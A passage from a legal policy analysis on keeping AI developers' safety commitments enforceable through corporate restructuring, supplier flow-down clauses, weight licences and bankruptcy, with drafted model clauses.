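Under the general rule, the panel would first find that B could release a model without tests that A would have owed. Emails in which A's directors chose 45% and 20% "to keep the Evaluator out" would establish A's purpose. Without such emails, A would still need records showing another reason for choosing those numbers. As in *Deans Knight*, the panel could then find that A had the functional equivalent of what the contract restricted. A could not complete the deal unless B signed. If the deal had already closed, A would have to cut off its support, but the panel could not order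 B to do anything. If B no longer needed A, it could release the model anyway, and A would be liable for the breach.

Now suppose A moves its robotics group into a separate company because some investors want to finance only robots. The company takes some of A's code and a tenth of the Core Team, and it trains small models that control warehouse machines. No frontier model goes untested, so the arrangement does not meet the condition in Clause 2(a), whatever A's purpose was. A could still ask for clearance, since the company might later train a much larger model. The panel might clear the plan on condition that the company signs the contract before it begins to train a frontier model. Without that condition, and without evidence that A had expected the company to train a frontier model, the general rule would not cover the later model.

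### Vagueness, investment and unclear purposes

A company can measure 25% of the votes but cannot measure whether "nobody could reasonably regard" a result as consistent with a purpose. The draft reduces this problem, but does not remove it, by requiring a bad purpose as well as a bad result and by offering clearance. A tax authority deals with thousands of companies, so its rulings gradually show where the boundary lies, whereas a contract with one developer may produce a single dispute in ten years. Several developers could share a panel and its published summaries, which would give them more precedents.

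Uncertainty can also deter investors. The New York City Bar Association (2023) made this argument against a state law that makes certain shareholders personally liable for employees' unpaid wages, saying it made New York "a particularly unattractive jurisdiction in which to incorporate". More broadly, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* predicted that the RAISE Act would create "substantial obstacles to innovation". The wage law is a poor comparison for the draft, because it applies to investors who did nothing wrong, while the draft makes no investor liable. SB 1047's clause was closer, since it could have made a parent company pay, but only after a deliberate and unreasonable attempt to avoid liability. Still, a 20-day wait for clearance is a drawback, because a buyer in a competitive auction might choose a target that doesn't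 need it.

The most serious difficulty is that many safety commitments state their purpose too vaguely for anyone to show that an arrangement defeats it. The government lost *Canada Trustco* because the Court could not find in the law the purpose the government relied on. A promise to "manage risks responsibly" would be even harder to enforce this way, because almost any restructuring is compatible with it. Clause 1 of the draft therefore describes a result that the panel can check. This precision makes the rule narrower. If B used its model only inside the company, nobody would have released anything, and the arrangement would not be abusive. A drafter who wants to cover internal use would need to include it in the stated purpose.

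Legislators would face the same choice. The California Legislature wrote in SB 53 that it intended "to create more transparency". If it added a general rule without changing that aim, a court could stop a developer from restructuring to avoid publishing a framework, but would have much less reason to stop a buyer that published a weak framework of its own and ended A's tests.

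## Passing safety duties to subcontractors, cloud partners and joint ventures

A safety commitment can also fail without any restructuring, because developers share their work with other companies. Developer A might hire a laboratory to test a model, buy training data from a vendor, and let a cloud company host the model and sell access to it. A's contract with the outside body binds none of these companies. If the cloud company puts a new version on sale before testing ends, the outside body has at most a claim against A. A flow-down clause requires A to put the same duty in its contracts with suppliers and partners, who must then include it in their own.

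### One duty in a defence supply chain

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, uses a flow-down clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, to protect sensitive but unclassified information such as technical drawings. For example, an aircraft manufacturer with a department contract might order wings from a second company, which sends drawings of some metal parts to a machine shop.

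The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2016) requires the manufacturer to include the clause in any subcontract that involves such information, changing only the names of the parties. The copied text includes the flow-down paragraph itself, so the wing company must pass the clause on to the machine shop. If a company refuses the clause, the information must stay off its systems. Contracts solely for off-the-shelf products are exempt.

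If hackers break into the shop's network, *Subpart 204.73* of the same regulations requires the shop to report it directly to the department within 72 hours of discovery. The shop then gives the report's number to the wing company, which passes it to the manufacturer. The department gets the facts quickly, and the shop doesn't have to share confidential details with its customers.

Enforcement is less direct. In 2016, companies asked the Department of Defense how it would enforce the clause beyond the first tier of suppliers, and it answered that this was up to the prime contractor, the company that holds the government contract. Some buyers fill this gap in their own purchase terms. For example, Crowley (2024), a shipping and logistics company, gives the government every right and remedy that Crowley has against its supplier.

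The government can also use the False Claims Act, which covers anyone who knowingly causes a false claim for federal money. Swiss Automation, an Illinois machine shop, supplied parts to prime contractors and allegedly failed to protect the drawings for those parts. It paid $421,234 to settle, according to the Department of Justice's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*, and no court decided whether it was liable. A former quality-control manager started the case by suing in August 2022, more than three years before the settlement, and received $65,291 of the money.

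A contractor's owner can also have to pay. The Department of Justice's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M* describes a False Claims Act settlement with Aero Turbine, which held an Air Force contract, and its owner, the investment firm Gallant Capital Partners. A's outside body could not use this Act, because A's promise to test models involves no claim for government money.

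### Data-protection and health-privacy contracts

European data protection law makes a company that processes data for a client liable for its subcontractors. Suppose a hospital hires a records company, which stores the records with a cloud company. Under Article 28(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the records company's contract with the cloud company must impose the same data protection duties that the records company owes the hospital. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend* explains that the same rule applies to each further supplier. If the cloud company fails in its duties, the records company is still "fully liable" to the hospital, as the legal news site Lexgo notes. The hospital can therefore claim against the records company without having to work out which supplier was at fault.

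The hospital has duties too. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the European Data Protection Board concluded in 2024 that the hospital must receive details of every supplier in the chain and check that each one can meet the law's requirements. It doesn't have to read every contract, and can check less thoroughly where the risk is lower.

HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, also requires a written contract at each step. Since 2013, suppliers and their subcontractors have answered directly to the federal health department for many of the same duties. The department applies the rules to a cloud company that stores only encrypted records and has no key. In 2016 a North Carolina clinic, Raleigh Orthopaedic, paid $750,000 after it gave a company the X-rays of about 17,300 patients without first signing such a contract.

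| Rule | Who answers for a lower-tier supplier | Direct action by the government against that supplier |
|---|---|---|
| US defence clause | The prime contractor, to the department | Only through other laws, such as the False Claims Act |
| GDPR | The first supplier, to its customer | Yes |
| HIPAA | Mainly the supplier itself | Yes |

The GDPR's approach is the easiest for a private contract to copy, because A can accept liability for its partners without their consent. But a payment from A would not get an untested model tested, so the outside body also needs rights against the partner.

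### What auditors found

The main defence audits cover companies with direct government contracts, so they are only indirect evidence about suppliers further down the supply chain. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) selected 26 of 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million. It assessed nine, because the others had expired contracts, no sensitive information or only government-owned systems. It found deficiencies at the nine, including weak passwords, unfixed vulnerabilities and poor oversight of outside companies that protected their networks. The sample was not random, so it does not give a failure rate for the industry.

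The auditors also found that the department's contracting offices did not always know which contracts involved sensitive information. The offices are even less likely to have known which subcontracts did.

In 2016, the department required no certification, reasoning that a contractor agrees to comply by signing the contract. From late 2020, it required many contractors to report a score for their own security. MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported 104 out of a possible 110. A consultant later put the true figure at minus 142, but the company took almost a year to correct its score. It had also used an outside email host without requiring the host to meet the department's security standard. The company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle, according to *Defense Contractor MORSECORP, Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025).

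The 2020 rule did not apply to existing contracts. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) warned that security problems at existing contractors could therefore go undetected. A would have the same problem if it adopted a flow-down clause today, because its current hosting and data contracts would not change until they were renewed.

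The department responded to the failures of self-reporting with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which began to appear in contracts in November 2025. Its second phase would have routinely required assessments by outside firms from 10 November 2026. In July, the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced the suspension of that phase, citing costs that were driving companies out of defence work. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) cites a government estimate that puts the cost for a small company at up to about $593,800.

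The department received more than 1,100 responses to its review, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). In October its task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). For now, the 2016 clause binds contractors, who mostly assess themselves, although the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the department may still require an outside assessment for a particular contract. The government also continues to bring cases. Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay about $2 million in September, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement*.

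A safety commitment needs outside checks for the same reason the defence clause does, but a small data vendor could not afford an assessment on this scale, so its duties should depend on what it handles.

### Evaluators, data vendors and cloud hosts

An evaluation contractor often gets a model before release, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. It should therefore have a duty to protect the model and keep dangerous findings confidential. The duty not to release an unsafe model should stay with the developer. A data vendor may never see the weights, but the instructions it works from can reveal how a developer trains and tests its models. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI had kept thousands of pages of project documents for clients such as Google, Meta and xAI in files that anyone with the link could open.

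Cloud companies take over more of the developer's role. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to Anthropic's Claude models through its Bedrock service. According to its 2025 documentation, AWS kept its copy of each model in accounts that the developer could not access, and Anthropic did not see customers' prompts or the model's answers. AWS screened both prompts and answers for misuse automatically, without human review, and could send developers anonymised statistics. Customers also had to accept Anthropic's terms.

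Microsoft's terms for OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud were similar, except that Microsoft employees could review suspicious content. Some customers could get permission to turn off this review.

| Duty under the published terms | Anthropic's models at AWS | OpenAI's models at Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Test the original model for dangerous abilities | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Screen customers' use | AWS | Microsoft |
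| Have a person review suspicious content | Nobody | Microsoft, unless the customer has an exemption |
| Report misuse to the developer's outside evaluator | Nobody | Nobody |
| Withdraw a model when that evaluator orders it | Nobody | Nobody |

The companies' contracts with each other may fill some of these gaps, though they are mostly confidential. Protecting customers' privacy is a good reason to keep their conversations from the developer. But if a developer has promised to monitor misuse of its models, it can't keep that promise without the host's help.

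Microsoft also has its own rights to OpenAI's technology. In October 2025, the companies announced that these rights would last until 2032 and cover future models with human-level abilities, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement did not specify who decides which guardrails are appropriate.

An earlier safeguard, the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board, failed at least once. The board was meant to review major releases, but in late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India before the board had reviewed it. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it after The New York Times reported it in 2024. A shared review board therefore needs a way to stop a partner from going ahead before the review is complete.

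### Information duties under the EU AI Act

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give companies that build it into their own AI systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. This must include the acceptable-use policy and technical instructions for integration, but need not include the results of the provider's safety tests. Providers of the most powerful models must document those results for regulators.

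Article 25 of the EU AI Act sets a contract rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider and its suppliers must set out in writing what information, technical access and other help each supplier will give. Suppliers must therefore help the provider comply with the Act, but the rule doesn't require them to adopt the provider's voluntary commitments.

A partner that modifies a model can become a provider. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model, and most modifications will use less. A cloud company that only hosts a model may have no duties of its own, since the Act's definition of a distributor refers to AI systems rather than models. A would still need a contract to make such a host follow A's testing rules.

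### A draft flow-down clause for Developer A

> 1. A Partner is a company that, by arrangement with A:
>    (a) hosts a Covered Model or sells access to it;
>    (b) tests a Covered Model or makes training data for one; or
>    (c) trains a frontier model with A's staff, code or computing power.
>    The Evaluator and companies that only use a model as customers are not Partners.
> 2. Before a Partner starts work, A will have it sign terms that the Evaluator can enforce directly. The Partner will:
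>    (a) protect any weights, code and test results it holds to the standard that applies to A;
>    (b) report any theft, break-in or serious misuse to the Evaluator within 72 hours of discovery;
>    (c) not release a Covered Model, a version it has changed or a model described in Clause 1(c) until the Evaluator has tested it; and
>    (d) obey any order to halt such a release.
> 3. The Evaluator may inspect the Partner's relevant records and systems once a year and after any reported incident. A current certificate from an independent auditor can replace the yearly inspection.
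> 4. The Partner will not pass any of this work to another company until that company has signed the same terms, including this clause, and the Evaluator has had 20 days to object on safety grounds.
> 5. A is liable to the Evaluator for a Partner's breach.
> 6. If a Partner does not correct a serious breach within 14 days, A will end its access and the Partner will delete its copies. Existing customers may keep using the model for up to 90 days, unless the Evaluator finds this too dangerous.

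Clause 2 gives the Evaluator a direct right like the government's in Crowley's terms, and Clause 5 adds liability for the next company, as in the GDPR. Clause 4 passes the duty down the chain, as the defence clause does, and lets the Evaluator look closely at a subcontractor that the Partner owns. US procurement text published by the Department of Energy (2026) similarly requires officials to review a subcontract carefully if ownership ties could reduce competition or raise its price.

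The duties vary with the work. A vendor that only labels data will never release a model, so Clause 2(c) places no burden on it. A should also make the terms update when its own contract with the Evaluator changes. Mercury Systems' *Flowdown Provisions for Commercial Items* does this for defence suppliers by giving the main contract's version of a clause priority over an older version.

In Move 3, the joint venture is a Partner whether or not it counts as A's affiliate. A cannot lend the venture researchers or computers until the venture has signed, so A should raise this requirement while the partners are still negotiating. The company that owns the other 51% may refuse to let an outsider halt the venture's releases. A would then have to give up the venture or persuade the Evaluator to accept weaker terms.

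The clause can also help after Move 2, the asset sale. A cloud company that has promised the Evaluator not to release untested versions of a Covered Model is still bound when the model's new owner becomes its customer. The owner could avoid this restriction by moving the model to another host. The clause also doesn't help with weights that anyone can download, which need licence conditions instead.

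### When the partner has more power

A can probably impose these terms on a small data vendor, but not on the cloud company that supplies its computing power. Few companies can host a frontier model, and the one that hosts A's may also be its investor, reseller and competitor. Moving to another host could delay A's next model by months.

In 2016, cloud companies told the US Department of Defense that they could not accept some of its terms because they did not know what data their customers stored. The department insisted that they report every incident on shared infrastructure, and acknowledged that the companies might have to change their commercial terms to do so. It could insist because it is a very large customer, but a single AI developer usually has much less leverage.

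A could ask for less, since a cloud company that refuses inspections of its data centres might still agree to report thefts of weights, share an independent auditor's certificate and withdraw a model on request. A could also rely less on the cloud company's promises by encrypting the weights and controlling the keys, although this is hard to do for a model in constant use. The best time to ask is before A signs a long contract or accepts the cloud company's investment. The change-of-control trigger drafted earlier also depends on the cloud company, which must agree to suspend training for it to work.

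A more general solution could follow the example of privacy law. Large cloud companies offer standard GDPR and HIPAA contracts because many of their customers can't legally use the service without one. If a legislature required a written safety agreement before anyone could host a frontier model, the cloud companies would have a similar reason to offer standard terms. They would probably write those terms to suit themselves, so the law would need to specify the minimum duties. Developers could also jointly ask for common terms, though they would need antitrust advice first.

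## Attaching safety conditions to model weights through licences

The flow-down clause drafted for A does not bind a company that gets the weights without signing it. A duty attached to the weights would bind whoever held them. Land law has long recognised similar duties, and some AI developers try to create them for weights with licences.

### Covenants on land and on movable goods

A covenant on land is an owner's promise to do, or not do, something there. It "runs with the land" if it also binds later owners. In *Tulk v Moxhay* (1848), an English court enforced a promise to keep the garden in London's Leicester Square free of buildings. The defendant had not made the promise, but he knew about it when he bought the garden. American courts generally require an entry in the public land records, so that a buyer can find the covenant before paying.

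*Contract-Wrapped Property* (D'Onfro, 2024) explains that most countries limit covenants that require an owner to act, though the United States is more permissive. A drafter can often turn a positive duty into a negative one, for example by replacing "the owner will test the model" with "the owner will not release the model until the Evaluator has tested it".

Courts have mostly refused to enforce such promises against later buyers of movable goods. In *John D. Park & Sons v. Hartman* (1907), a medicine manufacturer made its wholesalers agree to control resale prices. A discount dealer who knew about the agreement bought the medicine from one of the wholesalers anyway. A federal appeals court held that the restriction could not bind a buyer that had not agreed to it. In a 1928 article, the legal scholar Zechariah Chafee argued that courts should enforce some restrictions on goods.

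A few courts have enforced a condition on the sale of goods against a later buyer. In *Nadell v. Grasso* (1959), a Californian company bought damaged containers of Kraft fruit salad and agreed to repackage the contents before selling them. It resold the containers to a firm that ignored this agreement, and the court enforced the agreement against that firm because it protected Kraft's reputation. D'Onfro notes that courts elsewhere have not adopted this approach. A's Evaluator has no brand on the model, so it would struggle to use this exception.

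The main objection to covenants on goods is that it is expensive to check which restrictions apply to a particular item. *The Cost of Personal Property Servitudes* (Mulligan, 2024) attributes this to goods being small, mobile and often interchangeable. Klerman and Bechtold, in *Personal Property Servitudes Revisited*, reply that registries and electronic tags can now give buyers notice. They also propose renewal fees, so that restrictions nobody values would lapse. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, adds to their argument that an owner who may refuse to sell at all should also be able to sell on conditions.

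Mulligan's objection is fairly weak for the private sale of a frontier model, because there are few such models and a buyer's lawyers would normally find the restriction before the sale. The objection is stronger for weights that anyone can download, which may exist in thousands of modified versions. A registry could identify a file by a digital fingerprint, but even slight retraining changes the fingerprint. The registry would therefore need to record which model each version came from, and someone would have to report this honestly.

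### Why a licence can do more than a sale

Intellectual property law can also restrict later holders, but selling an item usually ends the owner's control over it. Lexmark sold some of its patented printer cartridges at about 20% off to customers who agreed to use them once and return them only to Lexmark. Other companies bought the empty cartridges from those customers, refilled them and resold them. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark International* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Lexmark had exhausted its patent rights in each cartridge by selling it. Lexmark might still have a contract claim against its own customers, but it had no patent claim against the refillers. Copyright law has a similar rule for lawfully made copies, such as second-hand books.

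A licence gives permission to use something without transferring ownership. The Court stressed that a patent owner who grants a licence can choose to give up only some of its rights. If A licenses its weights instead of selling them, it can likewise limit what the licensee may do, provided A has rights in the weights.

Copyright makes such limits especially powerful for software. In *MAI Systems v. Peak Computer* (1993), a federal appeals court held that running a program makes a copy of it in the computer's memory. Anyone who runs the program may therefore need the copyright owner's permission, even if they bought the disk second-hand. If copyright protects weights in the same way, every later holder of A's model needs a licence, and A can set the terms.

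### Conditions and covenants in a licence

In licensing law, a covenant is a promise by the licensee, and breaking it is a breach of contract. A condition limits the permission itself, so a licensee that ignores one is acting without permission and may be infringing copyright.

The Federal Circuit distinguished licence conditions from contractual promises in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen managed a group that wrote free software for model railways. The software's licence let anyone copy and change it "provided that" they met certain requirements, such as marking their changes. A commercial competitor used some of the files without the authors' names, the copyright notices or a description of its changes. The trial court treated this as at most a breach of contract and refused a preliminary injunction. The Federal Circuit disagreed, because "provided that" normally creates a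 condition under California law and the requirements served the purpose of the licence. It sent the case back, and the trial judge again refused a preliminary injunction, this time for lack of evidence of harm.

A condition must also relate to something copyright controls, such as copying or distribution. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a game company banned players from using bots. Another federal appeals court treated the ban as a covenant, because a player who used a bot broke the game's rules without infringing copyright. A condition that a licensee may distribute a model only after the Evaluator has tested it fits this rule well, while a ban on using the model to spread disinformation fits less well.

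Licence conditions can still be effective after a company is acquired. Cisco bought the router maker Linksys in 2003. In 2008 the Free Software Foundation, which owns the copyright in many free programs, sued Cisco for distributing some of them in Linksys products without following the licence. Cisco settled the next year. Cisco needed permission for its own distribution, so the foundation did not have to prove that Cisco had inherited a promise from Linksys.

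### Whether the law protects weights

All of this depends on whether A has copyright in its weights, and it may not. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, give three reasons for doubt:

- American copyright requires a human author, but an automated training process sets the individual numbers.
- Copyright does not cover purely functional things, and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.
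- The United States has no separate right in databases, and most developers do not own the data they train on.

Copyright protects compiled software, which is also a long series of numbers that people cannot read, so a developer could argue that it should protect weights too. Henderson and Lemley reply that compiled software is a translation of code people wrote, whereas nobody writes weights. The developer's best response is probably that its staff chose the data, wrote example answers and adjusted the model until it behaved as they wanted. A court might find enough human creativity in those choices, but they determine the numbers only indirectly.

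The human-authorship rule has since become firmer. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register an image that its owner described as made "autonomously by machine", according to Reed Smith. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, according to the blogger Garrett Ham. Thaler named no human author, so the decision does not settle whether model weights meet the rule when a developer names its engineers as authors.

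Other countries may protect weights differently. In March 2025, a Beijing court used unfair-competition law, not copyright, to protect a model owned by Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, against a rival, according to the National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025). *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that the EU's special right for databases could cover weights. A court could reasonably disagree, because that right rewards investment in collecting existing data rather than creating new data.

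If a developer has no copyright in its model weights, its licence is only a contract. Suppose developer A licenses a model to B, which gives a copy to C without any terms. A can sue B, but C never agreed to the licence and needs no permission from A. Even the claim against B is uncertain, because some American courts will not enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright law leaves free to copy.

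Trade secret law gives A better protection before it publishes a model. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, information qualifies if its secrecy makes it valuable and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unreleased weights fit this description well. The owner can sue a recipient that knew, or had reason to know, that someone disclosed the secret in breach of a duty, so A would have a claim against C if C knew of B's restrictions. This protection ends once A publishes the weights. The right to sue also belongs to the owner of the secret, so when A willingly transfers the secret in Move 2, the asset sale, the Evaluator has no trade secret claim against the buyer.

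### What existing licences require

Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) let people use and modify a model but ban certain uses. A licensee that shares the model must impose the same bans on the recipient. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found RAIL licences on 12.1% of models and ordinary open-source licences on 61.5%. The table compares a RAIL licence with Meta's terms for Llama 3 and with Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that OpenAI used for its gpt-oss models in August 2025.

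| Licence | Modified models | Sharing a copy | Sale or merger of the licensee |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRAIL-M, used for Stable Diffusion | Bans continue, and also cover models distilled from the original | Recipient must accept the bans in an enforceable agreement | No rule |
| Llama 3 | Licensee owns its changes but must follow Meta's use policy | Recipient must get a copy of Meta's licence | Licence is non-transferable, but there is no rule on a change of control |
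| Apache 2.0 | Licensee may add different terms | Recipient must get a copy of the licence | No rule |

Llama 3's licence comes closest to an affiliate clause. A company must ask Meta for a separate licence if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. The requirement would therefore not apply to a small company that took the licence and was later bought by a large technology company.

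After its first Llama model leaked in 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown requests to sites that hosted the weights, but gave up as copies spread and recipients contested the requests. As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms, although people had openly used image models to make sexual images of others without their consent. San Francisco's city attorney did sue the operators of websites that offered to make such images, but a public authority can enforce the law without relying on a model's licence.

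### How restrictions disappear

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured what happens to licence terms as developers reuse models. They collected data on 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from the sharing site Hugging Face, then found 136,375 projects on the code site GitHub that used the more popular models. They grouped the licences by type and checked whether each model's terms were compatible with those of the project using it.

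They found a conflict in 35.5% of the 362,424 links between models and projects that they could classify. Most of these links ran from a model with an AI-specific licence to a project with a permissive one, which places few limits on users. Only 0.4% of the links from models with AI-specific licences led to a project that kept that type of licence.

The 35.5% figure probably overstates how often people broke a licence. A project may contain only code that downloads the model from elsewhere, and its developers can choose a permissive licence for that code without changing the model's terms. The result also depends heavily on which compatibility rules are used. When Jewitt and colleagues applied two older sets of rules, they found conflicts in only 1.1% and 3.2% of links. They argue, fairly, that the older rules overlook AI-specific terms. The study is better evidence that downstream projects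 stop showing the restrictions than that anyone acted unlawfully.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) avoids part of this problem by comparing models with modified versions that others made from them. A modified version normally contains altered weights from the original, so the original's licence matters directly. The study of about two million models also found a drift from restrictive licences, including those for Llama and Google's Gemma, towards more open ones. The paper suggests that developers feel more pressure to be open than fear of being sued.

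Legislation can make a licence term harder to drop. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain developers to label AI-generated content and to oblige their licensees to keep the labelling function working. If a developer learns that a licensee has disabled it, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. This duty to stop comes from the statute, so it does not depend on copyright in the weights. A legislature could protect a testing condition in the same way.

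### Restrictions on users and duties on owners

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) examined 77 clauses from seven responsible-AI licences and found that nearly all of them simply prohibit licensees from certain uses, such as discriminating or spreading false information. They do not require the owner to test its next model, secure the weights or stop training.

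Even a licence with a testing condition would not bind the owner, which needs no permission to use its own model. After Move 1, the reverse triangular merger, A still owns the weights, and its new parent can have A release the next model untested. In Move 2, the buyer of the weights becomes the licensor and can hold A's existing licensees to their terms while ignoring those terms itself. A licence therefore helps with safety duties only if someone other than the developer owns the weights.

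### Separating ownership from operation

A could transfer its weights to an independent body, the Holder, and take back a licence to operate them. The Free Software Foundation has a similar role for some free software, because many programmers have assigned their copyrights to it. For A, the main terms might read:

> 1. The Holder owns the weights of every Covered Model. A assigns its rights in each new Covered Model to the Holder as soon as training begins.
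> 2. A may run and modify a Covered Model. A may release a version of it only if the Evaluator has tested that version and has not ordered a halt.
> 3. A may not transfer this licence, including by merger. The licence ends 60 days after anyone acquires control of A, unless the new controller has promised the Evaluator to perform A's safety duties.
> 4. A may give a copy of the weights only to a company that the Holder has licensed on the same terms.
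> 5. The Holder may not sell the weights or waive Clause 2, except that it may transfer everything to a new Holder that accepts these terms. The Evaluator may enforce this clause.
> 6. Nobody may control both A and the Holder.

In Move 1, A's new parent gets a company that will soon lose its licence unless the parent signs. In Move 2, A has no weights to sell, and the buyer needs a licence from the Holder. The separation in Move 5 also fails, because A cannot put the weights into a subsidiary without the Holder's agreement. The outcome in bankruptcy is less certain, since the law gives a bankrupt company special powers over its licences.

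The arrangement does little about new models that the joint venture trains in Move 3 or the rival trains in Move 4, because A never owns them. The earlier clauses on affiliates and the Core Team would still have to cover those moves.

If copyright does not protect weights, the Holder's ownership consists mainly of a trade secret, a contract with A and control over the copies. The Holder would lose the trade secret if A published the weights, so the structure suits a model that A offers only as an online service. A would also have to fund the Holder in advance, just as it would have to fund a trustee.

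Investors may be the biggest obstacle. The weights are often a developer's most valuable asset, and a lender could not seize them if A defaulted. A might reduce this concern by giving the Holder no share of the profits and by promising investors that any buyer willing to accept the safety terms will get a licence. Even so, a newly founded developer would find the structure easier to adopt than one that has already raised billions.

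### Technical control of access

A developer that offers its model only through its own servers can enforce its rules by blocking users who break them, without having to sue. Similar technical controls could restrain the developer itself. The Holder could encrypt the weights and keep one of the two keys needed to load them, or A's computers could be set to run only versions that the Evaluator has digitally signed. A new owner that refused the safety terms would then be unable to use the weights.

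Lexmark tried something similar by fitting its discounted cartridges with a chip meant to prevent reuse, but refillers found ways around it. Weights are vulnerable too, because a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and anyone with enough control over the machine may be able to copy them then. Specialised hardware can make this harder, but a company that owns the data centre and employs its engineers has plenty of time to try. The Holder should therefore have an independent operator run the computers where it can, and the contract should provide a backup key in case the Holder fails.

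## What happens to commitments and model weights when a developer goes bankrupt

Most of the clauses drafted so far rely on the Evaluator being able to sue Developer A or get an injunction against it. Both remedies are much weaker in a bankruptcy auction (Move 6), because a judge can let A abandon its contracts and let a buyer take the weights free of them. Statutory duties on whoever runs the business are harder to escape.

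### Money claims and continuing duties

Large American companies in financial trouble usually file under Chapter 11 of the Bankruptcy Code. The company, called the debtor, normally keeps its managers and continues to operate while it reorganises or sells its assets. Those assets form an "estate", which the managers must run for the benefit of creditors. An automatic stay stops most lawsuits against the debtor, so the Evaluator would need the judge's permission to sue A over an untested release. A government agency enforcing a safety law would not need permission, but the stay would prevent it from collecting a fine.

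Bankruptcy law converts most rights against the debtor into claims for money. Suppose A's assets sell for $5 billion. A owes $4 billion to secured lenders, who are paid first from the assets, and the bankruptcy case costs $200 million. That leaves $800 million to pay $8 billion of ordinary claims, or 10 cents on the dollar. If the Evaluator spent $2 million preparing for tests that A then cancels, it might recover $200,000, and nobody would test the model.

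Some duties are not money claims. In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), a businessman had failed to clean up a hazardous waste site, and the state had appointed a receiver to take it over. The U.S. Supreme Court held that bankruptcy released him from the clean-up order because the state by then wanted only money from him. But it added that anyone in possession of the site, including a later buyer, had to comply with Ohio's environmental laws. In *Torwico Electronics* (1993), the federal appeals court that covers Delaware held that a company's duty to stop a continuing leak of waste was not a money claim, even though the company had left the site.

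The Evaluator could argue that its right to halt a release is similar, because money can't replace a test. A would reply that the right comes from a private contract, and that breach of contract normally leads to damages. If the contract sets an agreed sum for each breach, that would support A's argument, even though such a term can help the Evaluator outside bankruptcy.

### Contracts that the debtor can reject

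Section 365 lets a debtor choose which of its unfinished contracts to keep. The debtor can reject a contract or assume it, which means correcting past defaults and continuing to perform. It can usually then assign an assumed contract to a buyer. Judges normally accept the debtor's choice if it makes business sense.

A's contract is unfinished because the Evaluator still has models to test and A still has to provide them. If A rejects the contract, the law treats A as having broken it just before the bankruptcy, which gives the Evaluator an ordinary money claim. In *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019), a trademark licence case, the Supreme Court held that rejection does not cancel rights the bankrupt company has already granted. The Evaluator could therefore argue that it keeps a licence to study a model it already has, but it could not make A submit the next one.

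A drafter might try to avoid this with a clause under which A loses its model, or owes extra duties, as soon as it files for bankruptcy. The Code makes most of these "ipso facto" clauses unenforceable because they would strip the estate of assets when creditors need them. A change-of-control trigger is safer because it applies whether or not A is bankrupt, but A can still reject the contract that contains it.

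An exception applies to contracts that other law forbids a party to transfer without consent, which generally include non-exclusive patent and copyright licences. In Delaware, a bankrupt company can't even keep such a licence if the owner objects. This helps the structure in which an independent Holder owns the weights and licenses them to A. It is less clear that the exception covers a licence based only on trade secrets, which may be the only rights the Holder has.

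### Free-and-clear sales

Under section 363, a debtor can sell assets outside its ordinary business if the judge approves. The judge can also let the buyer take them free and clear of other people's interests. Anyone with a lien (a lender's right over specific property) is then normally paid from the sale price.

Courts read "interests" broadly. TWA had settled a sex-discrimination case by giving flight attendants travel vouchers for life before American Airlines bought most of its assets in 2001. In *In re Trans World Airlines* (2003), the appeals court held that American did not have to honour the vouchers or answer for other discrimination claims against TWA. The court reasoned that otherwise bidders would have offered less and employees with these claims would have done better than other creditors.

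Publishers Clearing House, an American sweepstakes company, had promised some winners payments for life. In June 2025, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York heard the company's request to sell its assets free and clear of existing claims. The buyer did not take on the obligation to pay past prizes.

Land covenants can be harder to remove. In *Gouveia v. Tazbir* (1994), another federal appeals court refused to let a trustee sell land free of a building restriction, because the neighbours did not have to accept money in its place. The Evaluator could likewise argue that it does not have to accept money in place of testing. But section 363 also allows a free-and-clear sale where the law outside bankruptcy would permit one, and that law rarely holds a buyer to the seller's promises unless the property is land.

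The Evaluator must also act quickly, because if the judge approves a sale to a good-faith buyer, an appeal will usually achieve nothing unless the Evaluator gets a court to pause the sale before it closes.

### Laws that still apply

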